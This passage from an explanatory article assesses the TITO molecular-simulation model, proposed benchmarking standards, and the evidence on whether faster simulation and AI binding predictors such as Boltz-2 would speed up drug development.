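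Some developers also claim more than their tests show. Olsson and colleagues want at least one test on molecules that differ from the training data in the way the model is meant to handle. TITO meets this standard for size, because it was tested on peptides longer than those it was trained on. It does not meet it for chemistry, because its small test molecules came from the same collection as its training molecules.

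The remaining weakness mainly concerns Boltzmann generators, because some of their developers show only that the energies look right and don't report the effective sample size. Olsson and colleagues cite a model that seemed accurate on standard tests but misrepresented a rare state, and its effective sample size was only about 3% of the number of samples. They don't consider effective sample size a suitable measure for models like TITO. But TITO's close match in energies calls for the same caution, because a model's samples can have the right energies but the wrong configurations.

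### The proposed checklist

Olsson and colleagues turn these criticisms into a checklist with three levels. The first applies to every paper and includes separate figures for the resources used for data, training and running the model. TITO's developers report figures for training and running the model but not for data. The second level applies only when developers make a relevant claim. For instance, a claim about speeds requires a test of speeds, which TITO has. The third level, which is encouraged but not required, includes comparison with a classical method. Developers who can't run this comparison should at least name the method a chemist would otherwise use and explain why they left it out. The TITO paper does not do this for its speed claim.

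Olsson and colleagues defend such demands against the objection that they could slow down a young field. They reply that the first level takes almost no extra work, and that standards become harder to change once many papers have used the same weak tests. This is convincing in TITO's case, since estimating the computing time behind the training data takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

They also propose a shared collection of difficult test cases, each with a trusted result, its uncertainty and the computing time needed to obtain it. Developers could claim a speed-up only if their new model reached similar accuracy with less computing. The propiolamide could be one of the first entries. Its relaxation timescale is known to within about 0.01 microseconds for this force field, so the entry lacks only the computing time.

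## Whether faster simulation would speed up drug testing

The argument that runs from faster simulation to faster drug testing needs five premises:

1. Early testing takes up much of the cost and time of developing a drug.
2. Simulation can replace or narrow some of those tests.
3. Slow sampling, more than inaccurate force fields, holds simulation back.
4. Models like TITO predict the quantities that drug developers need, for the right systems.
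5. Better early choices shorten the whole path to an approved drug.

Chalmers University of Technology states the first of these in its press release and implies the rest. The researchers are cautious about the conclusion. Viguera Diez said that such models "could help" identify promising candidates "in the long term", and hoped the study would lead to more general techniques that "may ultimately" help develop new drugs.

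### How much of the work is early testing

According to Chalmers, a new drug often takes more than ten years to reach patients, and the early stages account for a large proportion of the cost and time. The release gives no figures for that proportion.

Najat Khan, research chief of the drug company Recursion, puts the industry average for discovery at 42 months, with 5,000 to 10,000 compounds made for each one that enters clinical trials (quoted in Buntz, 2025, *Recursion-MIT AI screens thousands of molecules before a single FEP run completes*). Those 42 months, a rough figure, are about a third of ten years, so most of the wait would remain even if discovery were instant.

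The share of the cost depends on whether one counts failed candidates. The table uses invented costs, in millions of dollars, for ten candidates, one of which reaches the market. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small group of people, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials measure its benefit in large groups.

| Stage | Candidates | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
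| Early testing | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Phase 1 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Phase 2 | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| Phase 3 | 2 | 250 | 500 |
| All stages | | | 1,410 |

Early testing makes up 8% of the money spent on the successful drug, but 21% once the nine failures are included. Interest would raise the share further, because companies spend this money years before they earn anything back. The premise is therefore plausible for cost, though trials still account for most of the spending in this example.

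By the same figures, halving the cost of early testing would save 150, or 11% of the total. If better early choices meant that both phase 3 candidates succeeded, the cost per approved drug would fall by half, to 705. A simulation method could therefore save far more by helping chemists choose better molecules than by only helping them choose faster.

### What chemists use simulation for

The most common use is to estimate how tightly a molecule binds to its target, usually a protein whose activity the drug should change. Chemists measure this with the dissociation constant K, the concentration of the drug at which it occupies half of the binding sites. The binding free energy is

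ΔG = kT ln K

with K in moles per litre. At room temperature, a change of 1.36 kilocalories per mole makes binding ten times stronger or weaker.

Free-energy perturbation (FEP) is the standard way to calculate the difference in binding between two similar molecules, A and B. The program simulates A and gradually changes it into B, for example by turning a hydrogen atom into a chlorine. For each small change it uses the formula

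F_B − F_A = −kT ln⟨exp(−(U_B − U_A)/kT)⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over configurations sampled with A's energy. The program does this once in water and once in the protein. If the change costs 3.0 kilocalories per mole in water but only 1.6 in the protein, B binds more strongly than A by 1.4, or about tenfold. No real molecule could make this change, but free energy depends only on the two end points, so the route between them doesn't matter.

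Buntz reports that one such calculation takes 6 to 24 hours and costs hundreds of dollars. Chemists use it to decide which molecules to make and measure in the laboratory, but it doesn't replace those measurements.

Even an imperfect ranking can greatly narrow the choice of which molecules to make. Suppose that binding strengths in a collection follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where one standard deviation is a tenfold difference. A chemist ranks 1,000 molecules using a method whose predictions have a correlation of 0.72 with the true values, then makes the top ten. Those ten will typically bind about 80 times more strongly than the average molecule. If the correlation were 0.62, the top ten from the same 1,000 would typically bind about 45 times more strongly. But if the less accurate method is fast enough to rank 100,000 molecules, its top ten would typically bind about 280 times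 more strongly than average.

This is one reason companies want faster simulation. Chalmers reports considerable interest from industry in simulations that are more realistic and help companies develop drugs sooner. But the example assumes that the correlation holds among the very best candidates, which is the hardest test for any method.

Simulation can also address how long a drug stays on its target. The average stay, called the residence time, is 1/k_off, where k_off is the rate at which the drug leaves. The dissociation constant combines this with the rate of binding, k_on:

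K = k_off/k_on

Two drugs can therefore have the same K but stay bound for very different times. If one binds and leaves a hundred times more slowly than the other, it might stay for almost three hours and the other for 100 seconds. Equilibrium methods can't distinguish them, so a model of motion such as TITO would in principle add the most here.

Solubility and membrane passage matter for drugs that people swallow. A drug dissolves well if its molecules lose little free energy by leaving the solid crystal for water:

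ΔG(dissolving) = ΔG(crystal to gas) + ΔG(gas to water)

A low or negative total means high solubility. In the simplest model of membrane passage, the permeability is

P = SD/h

where S is how much more readily the drug dissolves in the membrane than in water, D is how fast it diffuses there, and h is the membrane's thickness.

Viguera Diez and colleagues have not used TITO to predict any of these four quantities. In their paper, they mention the rate at which a drug leaves its target as an example of why slow motions matter. Olsson said in the press release that the researchers want to study how "happy" molecules are in a particular solution and whether they will pass through a membrane into a cell, but added that this "still lies in the future."

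Other methods are further along than TITO. FEP is already used routinely to predict binding, and *Computing hydration free energies and crystalline solubility of drug-like molecules with MACE* (2026) applies a machine-learned force field to both parts of the solubility problem. The second premise therefore holds for simulation in general, but it has not yet been shown for TITO.

### Inaccurate forces or too little sampling

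The third premise is weakest for the molecules that TITO can handle. TITO's median errors in relaxation timescales are equivalent to an error of 0.1 to 0.2 kilocalories per mole in the height of an energy barrier, and force-field errors are often larger.

Machine-learned force fields are meant to reduce these errors. The University of Luxembourg's *AI model unlocks simulations of large biomolecules with quantum accuracy* (2025) describes one of them, SO3LR, as a hybrid in which a neural network learns the complicated quantum effects between atoms at short and medium distances, and physical equations cover long-range forces, which matter more as molecules get larger. The first version was trained on 4 million molecular structures.

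*SO3LR Tauri* (Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a new version trained on 148 million structures covering 85 elements. The table gives average errors against detailed quantum-mechanical calculations, in kilocalories per mole.

| Test | First SO3LR | Tauri, medium | Tauri, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of twisting drug-like molecules | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Small models of protein–drug contacts | 2.67 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
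| Fifteen protein binding sites, each with a ligand | 8.75 | 3.81 | 6.42 |

An error of 0.62 in the energy difference between two shapes changes the predicted ratio of those shapes almost threefold. Older force fields can have much larger errors. On sugars, the medium version of Tauri had an average error of 1.36, compared with 2.96 to 5.55 for specialised classical force fields and simplified quantum methods. Errors for whole binding sites are large in absolute terms, but the medium model's error is only 2.1% of the interaction energy. Some of that error should cancel when chemists compare two similar drugs.

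Agreement with quantum calculations doesn't guarantee agreement with experiments. Kabylda and colleagues simulated water and 15 other liquids. The medium Tauri model's densities differed from the measured ones by an average of 6.3%, compared with 2.4% for OPLS4, a classical force field. Tauri's average error for how fast molecules diffuse was 47%, compared with 28% for OPLS4.

GAFF, the force field used to generate TITO's small-molecule training data, had a 50% error in diffusion, which is how fast molecules move. The comparison with the other two figures is rough because they include a correction for the size of the simulated box and GAFF's does not. Still, a TITO model that reproduced GAFF perfectly would have the same errors.

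FeNNix-Bio1, a rival machine-learned force field, has a stronger result on a quantity that drug developers use. *A Foundation Model for Accurate Atomistic Simulations in Drug Design* (2025) reports that it predicted the hydration free energies of more than 600 molecules with an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole. FeNNix-Bio1 was trained only on quantum calculations, not on the measurements used to test it. *The Convergence Frontier* (2026) lists binding free energies and chemical reactions among the model's other uses.

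*Quantum-Accurate Vibrational and Conformational Dynamics from Small Molecules to Proteins* (Suárez-Dou, Gallegos and Han, 2026) compared several machine-learned force fields with classical ones. The machine-learned ones were substantially better at reproducing quantum-mechanical forces, the relative energies of different molecular shapes, and measured infrared spectra, which reveal how molecules vibrate. SO3LR offered the best balance of accuracy and computing time, although Gallegos also helped to develop Tauri.

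For a drug bound to a protein, by contrast, there is good evidence that sampling is a serious limit. In *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the binding free energies of 200 molecules, 100 for each of two proteins, by running 25 simulations of 10 nanoseconds per molecule. They then repeated the simulations from a different starting position of the molecule in the protein. The two sets of results had a correlation of only about 0.45 to 0.60, although the force field was the same. If the simulations had been long enough for the starting position to stop affecting the results, the two sets should have agreed closely.

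A more accurate force field makes this problem worse because it takes more computation. For a system of 50,000 atoms, the medium Tauri model simulates 1.8 nanoseconds a day on one graphics processor, so a microsecond would take about 18 months. Kabylda and colleagues say that simulating slow processes such as protein folding requires faster models and better sampling, and they consider generative models a particularly promising way to improve sampling.

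The premise is therefore true mainly of proteins with drugs in water, which TITO cannot yet simulate. For small isolated molecules, a better force field would probably help more than faster simulation, and retraining TITO could combine the two improvements. If Tauri runs as efficiently on large batches of small molecules as it does on liquid water, repeating the 457 microseconds of small-molecule simulations, with about 20 atoms per molecule, would take one processor roughly 100 days. This is close to the earlier estimate of 131 days for the original simulations, so computing time alone is not an obstacle.

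### One candidate's path

The table follows one candidate through a typical project and marks where a model of small isolated molecules could help.

| Question | Would such a model help? |
|---|---|
| Does changing this protein's activity treat the disease? | No |
| Which molecules in a large collection bind to it? | Very little, without the protein |
| Which variant of a promising molecule binds best? | Partly, by showing which shapes the free molecule prefers |
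| Does it dissolve and cross membranes? | Partly, but water and the membrane matter too |
| How long does it stay on the protein? | No, without the protein |
| Is it safe, and how quickly does the body break it down? | Very little |
| Does it help patients? | No |

Faster simulation could most clearly help chemists choose between variants of a molecule. A flexible molecule usually has to hold a particular shape to fit its target. If the free molecule spends a share p of its time in that shape, holding it there takes a free energy of −kT ln p. For a share of 1%, this is 2.7 kilocalories per mole, which makes binding 100 times weaker than if the molecule always had the right shape. A chemist might add a ring or a bulky group to keep it in that shape, and could use a fast model to check many such changes before making any of them.

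TITO is designed to predict shares like p. But its small-molecule version was trained only on ringless molecules in a vacuum, so its estimate of p could be badly wrong for a molecule in water, or for one with a ring added to hold it in shape.

Predicting how drugs cross membranes raises a similar problem. Some larger drugs fold up in a membrane to hide their polar parts, then open again in water. The model must work in both surroundings and show how quickly the molecule changes shape between them.

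Models that include the protein are closer to what drug developers need. BioEmu2 is one, but its developers have not established how accurately it predicts slow binding and unbinding.

### Predicting binding without simulation

TITO and its successors also have to compete with models that skip simulation. The best known is Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and Recursion released in June 2025. It uses a protein's sequence and a drug's chemical structure to predict how the two fit together, and a second network uses that prediction to estimate how strongly they bind. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) trained the second network partly on 1.2 million laboratory measurements covering about 600,000 compounds.

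They describe it as the first AI model to approach the accuracy of FEP and say it is at least 1,000 times faster. Buntz reports that it takes about 18 seconds per molecule. Wan and colleagues needed about 75 seconds on a newer processor, still far less than several hours.

*Ruby* (2026) presents a later model, Ruby, for predicting how strongly compounds act on their targets. For comparison, the paper includes new runs of Boltz-2 on three of the original tests. The table gives the correlations with laboratory measurements.

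| Test set | Boltz-2, as first reported | Boltz-2, rerun for *Ruby* |
|---|---|---|
| 876 measurements from the OpenFE collection | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 140 protein–drug pairs from the CASP16 contest | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 87 compounds on four proteins | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On the OpenFE collection, FEP+, the best commercial version of FEP, has a correlation of 0.72, and the free OpenFE software has a published correlation of 0.63. Boltz-2 therefore comes close to OpenFE but not to FEP+. The two sets of Boltz-2 results differ, with neither consistently higher, so small differences between models on these tests mean little.

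Passaro and colleagues also tried Boltz-2 on eight sets of Recursion's unpublished measurements. The correlation was above 0.55 on three, and performance on the other five was limited. They present this as a reminder that success on public tests doesn't always carry over to real projects.

They then used Boltz-2 to search 460,160 compounds for molecules that bind to TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. They checked the ten it ranked highest with a form of FEP that estimates the binding of a single molecule. FEP predicted that eight of them would bind, compared with none of ten compounds picked at random. Ranking all the compounds with Boltz-2 would take one processor about three months at 18 seconds each, while FEP would take more than 300 years at six hours each.

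Nobody made or measured the chosen molecules for that study, so it shows only that one computer method agreed with another. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be optimistic, because Boltz-2 does unusually well on TYK2.

### What outside tests of Boltz-2 found

Wan and colleagues ran a much larger test of Boltz-2, on 16,780 compounds for the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19 and 21,702 for tankyrase 2, a cancer target. They compared its predictions with those of ESMACS, their own simulation method for estimating binding free energies. The correlation was 0.24 for the protease and 0.45 for tankyrase 2. Among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein, the correlation was close to zero. They conclude that Boltz-2 isn't precise enough for choosing the best candidates.

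The result for the top 100 is less damaging than it looks, because compounds at the top of a ranking have similar scores, which lowers any correlation among them. If both sets of predictions for tankyrase 2 followed bell curves with an overall correlation of 0.45, the expected correlation within the top 100 would be about 0.14. With 100 compounds, chance alone typically shifts the correlation by about 0.1.

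The small overlap between the two rankings is more informative. Under the same assumptions, about seven of Boltz-2's top 100 compounds for tankyrase 2 should also have been in the top 100 from ESMACS, but only one was.

This disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong, but Boltz-2's predictions matched laboratory measurements more closely. For 1,137 compounds with published measurements on tankyrase 2, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.77 for Boltz-2 and 0.23 for ESMACS.

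Wan and colleagues blame noisy data for the poor result of their own method, ESMACS. Laboratories often report different values for the same compound, in one case by 5.1 kilocalories per mole. For 271 compounds with several measurements, the average correlation between two randomly chosen measurements was 0.56. If that is typical, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about √0.56, or 0.75, with a single measurement. Noise can therefore explain why no method gets close to 1, but correcting for it would raise ESMACS's correlation only from 0.23 to about 0.31, which is too little to explain why it did so much worse than Boltz-2 on the same data.

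Their stronger objection is that Boltz-2 may have done well because it was trained on similar chemistry. Many of the measurements were in its training data. It did about as well on compounds added later, but those closely resemble the earlier ones, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new type of drug.

*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews several other tests with similar results. In one, Boltz-2 was better than docking, a quick method that fits a molecule into a protein's pocket and scores the fit. But Boltz-2's scores barely changed when researchers altered the molecule's position or the parts of the protein that touch it. In another test, on small "molecular glues" that hold two proteins together, the correlation between Boltz-2's predictions and the reference values was zero or negative for four of six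 targets.

*BoltzOmics* reports better results for Boltz-2 on proteins that matter to drug safety, including hERG, a heart channel that many drugs block by accident. Boltz-2's average correlation with measurements was about 0.75 for normal proteins, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for docking. For mutated proteins it fell to between 0.48 and 0.60, still better than docking. *ToolMol* (2026) compared the two methods on 32 compounds for the cancer target c-MET. Boltz-2's predictions explained 42% of the variation in simulated binding free energies, and docking explained 9%.

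The predicted structures also contain chemical errors. When Wan and colleagues added hydrogen atoms to the top 100 structures for each protein, 28 molecules for one protein and 30 for the other had the wrong number of hydrogens. For instance, Boltz-2 predicted some flexible rings as flat, which implies different bonds. These errors would matter to anyone starting a simulation from the structures.

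Boltz-2 is therefore a serious rival for sorting large collections of molecules, especially molecules of familiar kinds. *STORM* (2026) calls it the most widely deployed model of its type that predicts binding strength, but newer models already compete with it. Valence Labs (2026), Recursion's research group, reports that its Nesso-1 model is faster than Boltz-2 and at least as accurate.

Simulation still has an advantage when the answer depends on motion or on surroundings that these models leave out. Passaro and colleagues say that Boltz-2 often misses large changes in protein shape when a drug binds, and that its binding predictions do not explicitly account for water, ions or other partners. Boltz-2 also gives a single number for binding strength and does not predict residence time. A future version of TITO would be most useful for these problems and less useful for the first sorting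 of a large collection of compounds.

### AI-assisted drugs in clinical trials

The final premise is about patients, and there is little evidence on it so far. In July 2026, Wan and colleagues wrote that regulators had not yet approved any "AI-discovered drugs".

The most advanced relevant case is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that blocks TYK2. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger, whose simulations helped chemists choose which molecules to make. The Japanese drug company Takeda later acquired the drug. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) values the deal at $4 billion.

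A phase 3 trial compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), an existing drug that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, according to Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. That is one more patient with clear skin for every four or five treated with zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu.

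Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it blocks a related immune signal. A selective drug binds strongly to one protein and weakly to similar ones, and chemists can use simulation to work on this early. The case therefore supports the idea that better early choices can produce a better drug. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from simulation, because nobody ran the same project without it.

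It also doesn't show that those choices shortened the path to approval. Patients in the trial still had to take the drug for 16 weeks before doctors could compare the results, and regulators had to review them. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the US regulator expects to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027.

The evidence that AI tools save time comes mainly from companies. Khan said that Recursion makes a couple of hundred compounds for each one that enters trials, and that some of its programmes had gone through discovery in 18 months instead of 42. If that reduction held for every project, it would save two years of the more than ten it takes to develop a drug. But Khan was describing selected examples and credited a combination of AI tools, so the figures don't measure the effect of any one model.

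Finishing discovery sooner doesn't make a drug more likely to work. Many candidates fail because changing the target's activity doesn't help patients enough, or because the drug causes harm elsewhere in the body. Even a perfect simulation of a molecule's motion would not reveal that the developers had chosen the wrong target.
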